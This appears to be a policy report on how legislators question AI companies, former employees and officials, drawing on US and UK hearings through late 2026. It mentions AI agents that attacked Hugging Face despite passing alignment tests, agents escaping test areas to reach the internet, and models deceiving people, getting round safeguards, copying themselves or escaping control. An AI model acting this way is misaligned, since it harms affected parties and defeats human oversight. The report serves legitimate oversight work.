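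Academics can speak freely, though most of them know only what the companies have published. In December 2025 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer science professor, and Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who studies AI and work. One member asked them to rate their worry about superintelligent AI from one to ten. Yampolskiy said 11 and Mollick said four or five, according to the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025).

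Yampolskiy and Mollick, despite being so far apart, both said that big technology companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Their agreement is much more useful to a legislator than those numbers. Yampolskiy argued that the companies cannot control what they are building, and Mollick that they cannot foresee its effects, even with good motives. Mollick also volunteered that he was no expert on regulation and had no way of measuring the risk from superintelligence. Few witnesses are so forthcoming, so committees should ask all of them where their expertise stops.

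People affected by AI sometimes bring evidence as well as personal accounts. In September 2025, parents whose teenagers had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots told a Senate subcommittee about the messages they had found. Outsiders rarely see such conversations, and companies have good privacy reasons for not publishing them.

### Whom Congress usually calls

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, is the largest study of congressional witnesses, covering 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. It sorts them into 18 types by the organisation they came from. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25%. Corporations supplied 9%, think tanks and universities 8%, trade associations 6%, private citizens 3% and labour unions 2%.

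Ban and colleagues also measured how analytical testimony was by counting certain keywords in House transcripts. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these keywords, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. The difference between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. This method measures only vocabulary, so a parent reading out chat logs could give the committee the best evidence of the day and still score lower than a company lawyer who misled it.

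Committees called more officials, researchers and corporations when a hearing had no bill attached. When there was a bill, they called more witnesses from a wider range of groups, including more unions, trade associations and membership organisations. Ban and colleagues think committees use hearings without a bill to learn about an issue and hearings on a bill to gauge support. On AI, that would mean legislators hear from companies while still deciding what the problem is, and from unions once much of the bill has been written.

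Witness selection also varies with party control. When the president's opponents controlled the House, federal officials' share of witnesses at hearings on legislation fell by 2.6 percentage points, and researchers' share rose by about two. The president's opponents will control the House again from January 2027. Democratic chairs may then prefer professors to staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing and standards body. That would be a mistake at hearings on frontier AI, because CAISI's staff are among the few people outside the companies who have tested unreleased models.

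Committees also need staff to find good experts. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science, and cut committee staff at the same time. In the two House committees that had relied on the office most, researchers' share of witnesses then fell by at least 24% compared with other committees. The staff cuts probably explain part of the fall.

Legislators may be more interested in making speeches than in hearing from the researchers they invite. *Scientists in Congress* (Ban, Park and You) found that members of both parties grandstand more when they question researchers, especially those from think tanks. Committees can partly get round this by also asking researchers for written evidence.

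### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses in six hearings on AI oversight. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and then did a thematic analysis, marking passages of text and grouping them by the ideas they expressed.

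Leach found three assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of curing cancer and tackling climate change, and added that current systems could not yet do so. Senators later repeated such hopes without the caveat.
- AI is inevitable. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he did not think a pause in development was going to happen, although two of his witnesses had signed a letter calling for one.
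- American companies build AI that carries American values, so strict rules would help China.

In Leach's view, these ideas made present harms look like a price worth paying and made strong regulation look futile or unpatriotic.

Leach says that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and counts ten of sixteen, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of those were serving technology executives, or 14 if everyone with a past or present tie to the industry is included. The 14 include Yoshua Bengio, an academic who had signed the letter, and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta but whom the appendix lists under academia and civil society. Only two witnesses, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran a frontier AI developer.

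The witness list included nobody from a union, a consumer group or an organisation that independently tests frontier models. The only government witness was New Hampshire's secretary of state, who spoke about elections. Media executives represented one affected group, the companies whose articles developers had used to train models.

One person coded all the passages, and no second reader checked the coding. Leach also doesn't report how often each theme came up. The paper therefore shows that these assumptions were present in the hearings, but not how dominant they were.

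### What former employees add

At its last hearing, on 17 September 2024, the subcommittee heard from people who had worked inside AI companies. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, observed that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in what they said (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). He hoped these witnesses would test the executives' promises.

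William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, gave evidence that only an insider could. He testified that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of colleagues steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. A committee could follow that up by asking OpenAI for its security records. Saunders also warned that a model announced a few days earlier could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, but he had left the company seven months before and was presumably relying on what OpenAI had published about the model.

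Three former employees testified in New York on 5 October 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, came voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, appeared remotely under subpoena (Stan, 2026, *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*). Most headlines focused on Coxon's view that humanity will probably lose control of AI. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Someone who had never worked at these companies could hold either opinion.

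Their first-hand evidence was narrower. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Turner said he sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. He said Google signed the deal while two senior policy executives were still evaluating the document. The Council could ask Google for the document and the emails about it.

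Kokotajlo told the Council that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developer intends, and that OpenAI took days to find out about the attack. He had left OpenAI in 2024, so he was interpreting the event as an outside expert, which he is well qualified to do. Legislators could separate firsthand knowledge from interpretation by asking "did you see this yourself?" after each important claim.

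### Where former employees fall short

Former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly. Of the four insiders who testified in 2024, Saunders had left his company most recently, while Margaret Mitchell had left Google more than three years before testifying. Coxon's knowledge was much more current because he had resigned only a month before he testified, but he had spent just four months at Anthropic. He also worked on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, so he may have known little about how either company tested the finished product.

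Money can also affect what people say, or whether they speak at all. Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left two months short of that, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could gain when Anthropic looks bad, but he has accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to help his investment.

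In the same interview, Coxon said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He was concerned about where the industry was heading. A committee that asked him only about extinction would have missed this important concession.

The people who come forward are not a random sample of a company's staff. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety work at Anthropic before he quit. He also met Kokotajlo, who told him leaving was the right decision. Employees who think their company is careful rarely resign and say so publicly. A committee that hears only from people who left in protest will probably overestimate how unhappy the staff are, and it has no good way of telling by how much.

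Some evidence suggests that people who stayed share the worry. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Committees could look for more evidence by inviting current researchers to testify, or by asking companies for the results of anonymous staff surveys on safety.

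Contracts are another obstacle. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After press coverage, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it would release former staff from them. Ordinary confidentiality agreements, which cover technical and commercial secrets, are still common in the industry.

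### What the law protects

US law protects congressional witnesses well against some threats. Courts generally won't let anyone sue a witness for defamation over relevant testimony, although a witness who repeats the claim to a journalist may lose that immunity. It is a federal crime to threaten a witness to make them change their testimony. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from obeying a subpoena, so a former employee who wants to speak may welcome a "friendly" subpoena. A witness who testifies voluntarily, as Coxon did, is in a weaker position if the company sues for breach of contract.

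Protection against being fired has more gaps. Federal law protects employees of publicly traded companies who tell Congress about suspected fraud against shareholders, but it has no equivalent for someone at a private company who reports a dangerous model. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to fill that gap, and it included members of Congress among the people AI employees could safely tell.

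State laws differ on whether a legislature counts:

- California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or specified people inside the company. It does not mention the state legislature.
- California's older whistleblower law does cover testimony to any public body, but only if the employee reasonably believes that the information reveals a breach of the law. State officials decided that the July attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so an employee describing a similar event might not qualify.
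- New York's labour law is broader. It covers former as well as current employees, names Congress, state legislatures and elected local bodies, and applies to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. It is uncertain how far it would help someone who works in San Francisco.

In the UK, nobody can sue a witness over evidence given to a parliamentary committee. An 1892 act also makes it a crime to punish a witness for giving evidence, unless the witness gave it in bad faith. British prosecutors would find it hard to enforce the act against an employer in California.

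Company policies are no substitute for these laws. Dwyer told the New York Council that OpenAI has strong internal rules against retaliation, but she could not say why the researchers had lost their jobs. Staff who are considering talking to a committee will notice both statements.

One bill before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers a share of any fines that result from their reports, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. A reward could help someone who is about to give up valuable stock. It would also let the company's lawyers say that the witness is motivated by money, so a committee would want documents to back up the testimony.

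Without new laws, a committee can offer a nervous witness a subpoena, a closed session or a private meeting with the committee's lawyers. It can also ask the company to waive confidentiality on a named subject and, if the company refuses, publish its reply.

### Do company witnesses frame the law?

Leach argues that senators took up ideas from industry witnesses, but the order of events makes this hard to establish. Leach quotes Nvidia executive William Dally saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third.

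The argument about China has the same problem. Leach places Dally's remark about preserving America's lead at the first hearing, where Senator Chris Coons worried about the Chinese system, but Dally was not there. Some senators evidently already had these ideas when they arrived. They may have picked them up from companies in private meetings, but we can't tell that from the hearings.

The subcommittee's own proposals don't show how much the companies influenced it either. By September 2024, Blumenthal and Hawley wanted licences for high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body and liability for harm, which would have placed substantial constraints on companies. But Altman had himself asked for licensing in May 2023, and critics said that it would protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. Congress did not pass the proposals, so there is no resulting law to examine for the companies' influence.

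Companies often don't bring to hearings the facts that only they have, such as those about unreleased models and internal logs. This weakens the usual defence of inviting so many of them, which is that nobody else has the facts. In 2024, Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told a New York City Council hearing that when the city tried to find out what data had trained its own chatbot, Microsoft refused to say because the data was proprietary (Brennan, 2024, *Testimony by Kate Brennan, Associate Director of AI Now Institute*).

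Outsiders have also supplied important facts. Saunders described OpenAI's security gaps, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did, and congressional investigators tested chatbots' safeguards undercover. So the defence justifies calling a company's engineers and asking for its records, but it is a much weaker reason to give policy staff most of the hearing time to explain what the law should say.

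The charge that corporate witnesses frame the issue is strongest for hearings held before there is a bill, because Ban and colleagues found that committees call more corporations at that stage. Those hearings most need witnesses from outside the companies. Once there is a bill, a committee can make influence easier to trace by publishing what each witness asked it to change, so that readers can compare the requests with any later amendments. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gonzalez NYAIA Hearing Report* (2026) sets out each witness's feedback on a state AI bill across six panels.

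### A witness list for a one-day hearing

Suppose that a House committee in early 2027 wants to know how developers test models before release. It has one day and the power to issue subpoenas. Eight witnesses would get about 45 minutes each, in this order:

1. **A METR researcher who worked on the review of the Hugging Face attack.** This person has read internal records at OpenAI and can explain what the tests measure. The committee should ask for the terms of access in advance.
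2. **A CAISI official who tests models.** Government testers can compare developers, which no company can do. Some of the answers may need a closed session.
3. **A security engineer from Hugging Face.** This witness can describe the effects of a failed test from the victim's own logs.
4. **A former employee who ran tests at a developer and left within the past year.** Direct experience of testing matters more here than fame. The committee should offer a subpoena.
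5. **OpenAI's head of model testing.** By appearing after the outsiders, this witness has to respond to their evidence.
6. **Anthropic's head of model testing.** Logan Graham, who gave the most detailed company answer on risk in New York, would be a good choice. He should sit beside his OpenAI counterpart and answer the same questions.
7. **The OpenAI executive who approves releases.** Testers can say what they found, but they may not know why the company went ahead. This witness could also give details of the delayed releases that Dwyer mentioned.
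8. **An expert on safety testing in aviation or medicine who takes no money from AI developers.** Going last, this person can say which of the day's answers would have satisfied a regulator in that field.

The list leaves out chief executives, who would draw media attention and probably know less about testing than the people who run it. Policy staff, unions and consumer groups can send written evidence, and should be invited to testify once there is a bill to discuss. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX should receive the same questions as OpenAI and Anthropic, with a deadline for answering in writing.

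## Questioning company witnesses

The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) lists eleven British MPs at a June session on AI and the workforce. Suppose eleven legislators have one hour to question four witnesses, each from a different AI company. If the legislators share the time equally, each gets just under five and a half minutes. A member who spends 30 seconds putting one question to all four leaves each witness about 74 seconds to answer, with no time for a follow-up.

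Four members could instead each take 15 minutes and cover one subject. Each company would then get three minutes and 45 seconds on every subject, which is enough for an answer and one or two follow-ups. The other seven members would ask no questions during that hour, though they could lead the questioning of other panels. The committee would still cover only four subjects, so it needs to deal with as much as it can in writing beforehand.

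### Written questions first

The UK Treasury Committee, which oversees the finance ministry and the financial regulators, questioned six technology companies by letter in 2025 during an inquiry into AI in financial services. On 17 September its chair sent 12 questions, with only small differences in wording, to Anthropic, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Hillier, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*). She sent a shorter list of eight to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. She gave all six companies two weeks to reply and told them she would publish her letters and their answers. The committee published the replies on 9 October (Treasury Committee, 2025).

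The Treasury Committee asked every company the same thing, which made the differences between them easy to see. According to Radmore's *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee*, Meta replied that it had no specific strategy for financial services, whereas Anthropic described a product built for the industry.

The most useful question was about "critical third parties", suppliers that the Treasury can place under the financial regulators' supervision because so many banks depend on them. Hillier asked each company how designation by the Treasury would affect it. Radmore reports that the biggest providers expected to be designated and supported the scheme, but warned against duplicating existing oversight.

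In October an outage at Amazon's cloud business cut off some banking websites and apps. The next month the committee asked Treasury officials why they were taking so long to designate any critical third parties when several providers already expected to be designated, Financial Institutions News reported. In July 2026 the government named AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). Hillier had written to three of them. The written replies may not have sped up the decision, but they stopped officials from suggesting that the companies were the obstacle.

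Some of her other questions were too open. Asking a supplier what impact AI will have on financial services invites it to advertise. Hillier also asked every company except AWS how it ensured that its models avoided bias, which a company can answer by describing its policies whether or not they work. She could have asked which tests for bias in lending decisions each one had run on its current model and what the results were.

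The letters also did not request any documents. A committee can ask for the documents that support each answer, such as the test report or the version of a safety policy that applied on a particular date. If the company sends them two weeks before the hearing, staff have time to read them and members can spend the session asking about any inconsistencies.

Lawyers and communications staff can polish every sentence of a written reply, but witnesses on a panel have the advantage of hearing one another's answers. When Meta and Microsoft appeared together before a House of Lords committee in 2023, Meta's witness usually answered first and Microsoft's often began by agreeing with him. A committee can prevent this by collecting written answers from every company by the same deadline. At the hearing, the chair can also change the order in which the companies reply.

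### The House of Lords session of November 2023

That session was part of an inquiry into large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The witnesses were Rob Sherman, a policy vice-president at Meta, and Owen Larter, who worked on AI policy at Microsoft. The chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether a company could recall an unsafe model "like any product recall", and how that would work.

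Sherman spoke for about 240 words in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) without saying yes or no. He said that the answer depended on the technology and that companies should think about safety before release. He then described what "deployers", the businesses that build products on a model, should do, and mentioned a guide that Meta had written for them. He finished with acceptable use policies and licence terms.

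Stowell, the chair, was running short of time. She told Larter that she would move on unless he had something "really exciting" and different to add, and he let her. PC Gamer reported that Larter did not respond at all, though it acknowledged that the session was pressed for time. Larter looks better in the transcript, which shows that Stowell had all but asked him not to answer.

For Meta's own models, the correct answer was almost certainly no. The company had released its LLaMA models for others to run, and Sherman had told the committee earlier that outside developers had got the first one working on a laptop. Meta could not switch off a copy on somebody else's laptop. Stowell could have taken a few seconds to ask him to confirm that, but she had no spare time and moved on to the next topic.

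Baroness Harding got much further by staying on one subject. Larter had called for a licensing system for the most capable frontier models, so Harding asked Sherman whether he agreed that these models should be regulated. He broadly agreed but worried that only large companies could cope with licences. She asked what advance checks would look like without a licence. When he described companies assessing their own models, she asked whether there could be something closer to a financial audit. "Yes, that is exactly right," he said, and explained that companies would have to meet agreed standards and document that they had, and a regulator could then check their work.

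With three questions, she got Meta to describe a fairly specific form of regulation that it could accept. A later committee could quote that description back to the company.

### Four ways to avoid a question

The Lords transcript and a later hearing of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights contain examples of four common ways to avoid a question. At the later hearing, on 25 February 2026, Sherman again spoke for Meta and Ginny Badanes spoke for Microsoft.

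- **Moving to a principle.** In 2023 Lord Foster asked Sherman whether Meta was confident that it had used no copyrighted data to train its models. Sherman said that he was not the right person to discuss specific data and that Meta's approach was to comply with the law. Foster could have asked who the right person was, and for that person's written answer by a set date.
- **Moving to somebody else's duty.** Sherman's reply about recalling a model was mostly about deployers. In 2026 the committee asked whether Meta was doing enough about foreign actors using AI on social media. He encouraged people to be thoughtful about their sources, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. A member can reply: "Leaving everyone else aside, what can your company do?"
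- **Moving to future work.** Harding asked in 2023 whether existing frontier models were making misinformation worse "today". Sherman acknowledged that generative AI created new risks, but then turned to labels, watermarks and a transparency report that he would be happy to share when it was ready. Nobody asked when that would be.
- **Moving to uncertainty.** In 2026, when the committee asked about false answers from chatbots, Badanes said that truth is "at times subjective". A member could have asked how often Microsoft's chatbot got the answer wrong on a named test with agreed answers.

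These witnesses were not always evasive. Badanes, a Microsoft executive, also blamed "inherent flaws" in how language models are designed, and Sherman conceded that the models are not completely accurate. Sherman may have known very little about Meta's training data. If so, the committee had the wrong witness for that question and could have avoided this by sending the question in advance.

Repeating a question can help even when the witness never answers it. Foster asked Larter three times for Microsoft's view on paying the owners of copyrighted material. Larter talked about the need for clarity and large datasets, the law in the EU and Japan, and the danger of shutting out smaller companies. By the third attempt, readers of the transcript could see that Microsoft was unwilling to endorse payment.

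### When "we don't know" is a good answer

Witnesses are sometimes right to cite uncertainty. Alice Friend of Google had good reason not to give the New York City Council a figure for catastrophic risk, because nobody has a reliable method for calculating one. Pressing her harder would at best have produced an invented number. According to ABC Color, she said Google instead uses set frameworks to detect dangerous capabilities.

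A committee can judge a "we don't know" answer by asking whether the company could find out. "We don't know how likely a catastrophe is" may be the best answer anyone can give. But the company can find out how many times its agents left their test area this year, because it has logs. If the witness doesn't know the number, the right answer is "we will search the logs and write to you by the end of the month".

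Even a justified "we don't know" should lead to more questions. The committee can ask what the company has tried, what evidence would settle the matter, and why it decided to release the model without knowing. The last question is especially useful because the company made that decision, so someone there should be able to explain it.

### The UK hearing of 13 October 2026

On 22 September 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which was finishing an inquiry into the UK's economic strategy for AI, published letters to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of several AI companies were calling for stronger safeguards. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, wrote that the recent warnings showed UK policy was "not yet fit for the future" (LBC,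 *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*).

LBC said that MPs had "summoned" the companies, but the letters were invitations. The companies had until 29 September to say whether they would attend, and the committee wanted written answers before the session. There were ten questions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gives these examples:

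- Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or should the law require testing before release?
- Would they accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, such as models deceiving people, getting around safeguards, copying themselves without permission or escaping human control?
- What stops competition from causing a race to the bottom on safety, and which international requirements should be mandatory?

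Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that other questions dealt with what access AISI, the government's testing body, should have to models and training data, and with the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release. The published examples were mostly about what the law should be. They were likely to show where the companies disagreed but would reveal much less about what each company had been doing.

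In July the committee also requested a meeting with AISI. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

All four companies sent policy staff. Tom Duff Gordon represented OpenAI and Lord Booth-Smith represented Anthropic. Sherman was still there for Meta, and Larter now spoke for Google DeepMind. Four former employees of AI companies and several senior officials also gave evidence.

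#### The split on mandatory rules

Booth-Smith gave the clearest answer, saying that the rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon was more cautious. He agreed that some of the rules should be mandatory, beginning with incident reporting, and thought that relying entirely on voluntary commitments was a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models. He also supported an international convention.

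Larter and Sherman did not join them, and Infobae describes both companies as having refused to back mandatory rules. According to Infobae, when Larter was asked directly whether Google DeepMind supported a mandatory legal framework, he replied that its priority was to work on standards. Sherman welcomed the fact that the UK already had regulators for particular industries and so was not starting from scratch. Larter's reply is an example of shifting the discussion to future work. An MP could have asked whether those standards should be binding once they exist.

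#### What the companies said about withdrawing a model

The session also covered what a company would do if British security agencies or AISI warned it that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would look into the warning immediately and, if it controlled the model, could stop deploying or training it, or decide not to release it. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would take a model off the market if one of those bodies produced convincing evidence against it.

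Both added that their control depends on who runs the model. Other companies can host it on their own computers, and Duff Gordon acknowledged that OpenAI does not always have control when they do. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish report on the session, concluded that developers have no off switch that works in every situation.

Duff Gordon also offered an example of restraint as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously. He said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This is better evidence than a general promise because he named a model and gave a reason, but it would be stronger with the test results, the standard the model failed to meet and the name of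 whoever made the decision.

Booth-Smith told the MPs that Anthropic believed its released models were safe and had protections in place. He also said that the company was "learning a lot as we go" about how people use the models, and that the models could possibly help someone create biological or chemical weapons. Given that answer, "safe" means very little, and the committee needed to know what level of risk Anthropic considers acceptable.

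#### What officials admitted

The officials were more direct than the companies. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, even one it considers dangerous. He said AISI does not certify models or give them a yes or no. It can only test the models that companies choose to hand over. AISI answers to the Cabinet Office. When MPs asked the department's most senior official, Cat Little, whether the whole system was voluntary, she said that for the moment it was.

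Meanwhile, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, was giving his annual speech on threats to the country nearby. He said his biggest worry about the misuse of AI was that it could help people make biological weapons, although this had not yet happened. Byrne told Wired that McCallum's statement about the danger and the statement about the voluntary system were together all that people needed to know.

### What was new

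Much of this was already public. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights had reported that AISI had no legal powers and that regulators could not block a dangerous release, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The practical consequences were also known, since Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) had reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to give AISI its latest model for testing. De Zoete and Little confirmed all this in public, which makes it harder for ministers to suggest that AISI is a regulator.

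The companies had also voiced support for regulation before the hearing. Anthropic's leaders had been calling for rules for weeks. OpenAI had published a case for mandatory safety requirements, including independent assessments, and TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* had already covered it. Meta had told the human rights committee in February that the UK's approach was "thoughtful and sensible", so Sherman's praise for existing regulators was no surprise.

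The hearing allowed a direct comparison because all four companies faced the same question on the same afternoon. Two would not say yes, so ministers can no longer assume that the industry as a whole wants binding rules, or that it opposes them. The answers about withdrawing a model were probably the most useful, since they included a conditional promise and an admission about its limits.

That promise looks weaker given Anthropic's decision not to submit its latest model. The company says it would act on convincing evidence from AISI, but AISI will find it hard to produce such evidence about a model it could not test before release. The committee should ask what evidence the company would find convincing, who there would decide, and whether AISI will get Anthropic's next model in time to look for problems.

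### The same witnesses, three years apart

In 2023 Stowell asked in general terms whether companies could recall a model, and the answer described what deployers should do. In the 2026 discussion, the witnesses were given a specific scenario that included a warning from a named public body, and OpenAI and Anthropic said what they would do and where their control ended. The clearer scenario probably helped, but OpenAI and Anthropic also keep more control over their main models than Meta had over LLaMA.

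Stowell had asked Sherman and Larter about this point, but TVN24 reports no answer from either. The committee eventually answered the question itself in its November report. According to the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee said that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely.

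Both men also sounded less keen on regulation than they had in 2023. Larter had then wanted licences for the most capable models, but in 2026 he would not endorse a mandatory framework. He had moved from Microsoft to Google DeepMind, so the comparison shows a difference between the two companies and is not evidence of his own opinions. Sherman's case is more interesting because he spoke for Meta both times. In 2023 he had told Harding that companies could be required to meet agreed standards, with a regulator checking their work. An MP could have read him that passage from the transcript and asked whether it was still Meta's position. He might have said yes, since praising existing regulators does not rule out such a requirement.

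Searching old transcripts is one of the easiest ways to prepare for a hearing, because the same few policy executives appear before one committee after another and their earlier answers are usually free to read online.

### Speeches and public pressure

Members also use up time themselves. In the 2023 session, Lord Griffiths spoke about his experience of copyright as an author and ended by wondering whether he had answered his own question. Stowell asked him whether there was a question in his remarks and decided that there was not.

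That was harmless, but some members make speeches on purpose. *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), by the political scientist Ju Yeon Park, defines grandstanding as using a hearing to send political messages to the public. Park collected transcripts of 12,820 hearings held by US House committees between 1997 and 2016. People judged a sample of members' statements, and Park used their judgements to train a computer model that scored the rest.

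Grandstanding was more common among members of powerful committees who did not chair them, and among minority-party members when the other party held both Congress and the presidency. Park argues that members with little influence over legislation use hearings to please their supporters instead. Park's later paper, *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023), found that members who grandstanded more won a larger share of the vote at the next election.

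If voters reward speeches, asking members to make fewer is unlikely to work. A committee would do better to change how it divides the time, for instance by letting one member or a staff lawyer question a witness for half an hour. However, Park's results come from the US House and may not apply to British committees, where party competition is usually less intense. A score based on the words of a statement also doesn't measure whether the statement drew a useful answer.

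Some legislators would reply that public pressure is one purpose of a hearing. According to Infobae, Byrne told Wired that the October session was meant to expose the differences between the companies and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. It succeeded by that standard, and a British committee has few other ways to influence a company based in California.

A chair who already knows what a hearing should demonstrate has less reason to ask questions that might complicate the story. Byrne's session produced a memorable contrast between four companies but, as far as the press coverage shows, few new facts about their models. Public pressure also works better when it is specific. A company would find it much harder to ignore a headline about its being the only one to refuse to publish a particular test result than a headline about MPs' distrust of self-regulation, which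 applies equally to its competitors.

### Turning "Are your models safe?" into questions that can be checked

"Are your models safe?" is a bad question because answering "yes" commits the company to almost nothing. "Safe" could mean safe for children, safe from thieves or unlikely to help a terrorist, and the company can choose whichever meaning suits it. A better question specifies a model, a period and something the company has measured or decided. The table splits the question into five that a committee could send to every developer.

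| Question | What a full answer would contain | What could later show that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which models did you release or start using internally this year, and who outside the company tested each one beforehand? | A list of models, dates and testers | The testers' own records |
| For your most capable released model, what result in your biological weapons tests would have stopped the release, and what was the actual result? | The limit, the date you set it, and the score | Earlier versions of the safety policy, or the full test report |
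| How many times this year did a model go outside the area it was allowed to use in a test, and how did you search for such cases? | A number, a definition, and the records searched and not searched | Court documents, reports from victims, or a later search |
| If AISI warned you tonight that this model was dangerous, which copies could you switch off within 24 hours? | A list of the copies you run, those other companies run, and those you cannot reach | Contracts with the hosting companies, or a practice shutdown |
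| Which known weakness will you fix before your next release, and by when? | One weakness, one change and a date | The release itself, if it comes first |

Each question has two or three parts, so a company might answer the easiest and skip the rest. Numbering the parts makes a missing answer obvious. The committee also has to define terms such as "incident". Otherwise, OpenAI and another company could use the word to mean very different things, and the company with the broader definition would appear to have the worse record.

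There may be good reasons to keep some answers private. For example, a detailed account of what a model can do with biology could help people who want to cause harm. In such cases, the company can give the committee the full answer in confidence and publish the date, the type of test and whether the model passed. The company should also say who decided that the rest was too dangerous to publish.

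Once members have these answers, they can use the hearing to ask about gaps and surprises. If three companies can switch off nearly every copy within a day and the fourth cannot, members should spend most of their time on that subject questioning the fourth.

### After the hearing

Witnesses often promise to send something later, and a promise without a date is easy to forget. When Sherman offered the Lords a forthcoming transparency report, the chair could have asked which month it would appear and had the answer recorded. A staff member should list these promises during the session, and the chair can read the list aloud at the end so witnesses can correct it.

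The committee should then write to each company within a few days. The letter should quote the questions the witness did not answer, list the documents the witness promised and set a deadline. The chair should say in advance, as Hillier did, that the committee will publish both the letter and the reply. If a company misses the deadline, the committee can publish a table showing which companies have answered which questions.

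After the October hearing, for example, a follow-up letter to the four companies could have included these requests:

- OpenAI: the test results that led it to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, and the changes it would require before releasing a successor.
- Anthropic: the evidence that would persuade it to withdraw a model, and the date by which AISI could start testing its next one.
- Google DeepMind: the standards it is working on, when it expects them to be ready, and whether it would accept a law that made them binding.
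- Meta: whether it still supports the audit-style regulation that Sherman described in 2023, and which of its released models it could no longer recall.

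## Company visits, demonstrations and private briefings

Outside hearings, legislators can visit a company's offices, watch its staff demonstrate a model, or talk to them in a briefing closed to the public and press. People usually speak more freely there than in a hearing, but the meetings leave much less of a record, and the company has to agree to take part.

### A visit is not an inspection

When legislators visit a company, the company decides which staff they meet, which documents they see and which version of a model it demonstrates. It can refuse a request without giving a reason.

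Government inspectors have legal rights that invited visitors lack. US Food and Drug Administration officials can enter a drug factory at any reasonable time, examine its records and take samples, and a company that turns them away breaks the law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at American nuclear power plants.

A visit is best for learning how people work, such as who receives a security alert at night, how long a test takes, or who has to approve a release. It is a poor way to check whether a model is safe. A delegation to OpenAI in June 2026 could have watched an impressive test in a sandbox and left reassured, even though agents had been reaching the internet since late May.

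### Planning a visit

Before a visit, the committee needs a question that the visit can answer, such as "How would Anthropic notice that an agent had left its test area?" Staff can respond by showing the visitors what they would do. If the aim is as broad as "learning about AI", the company will fill the time with presentations of its products.

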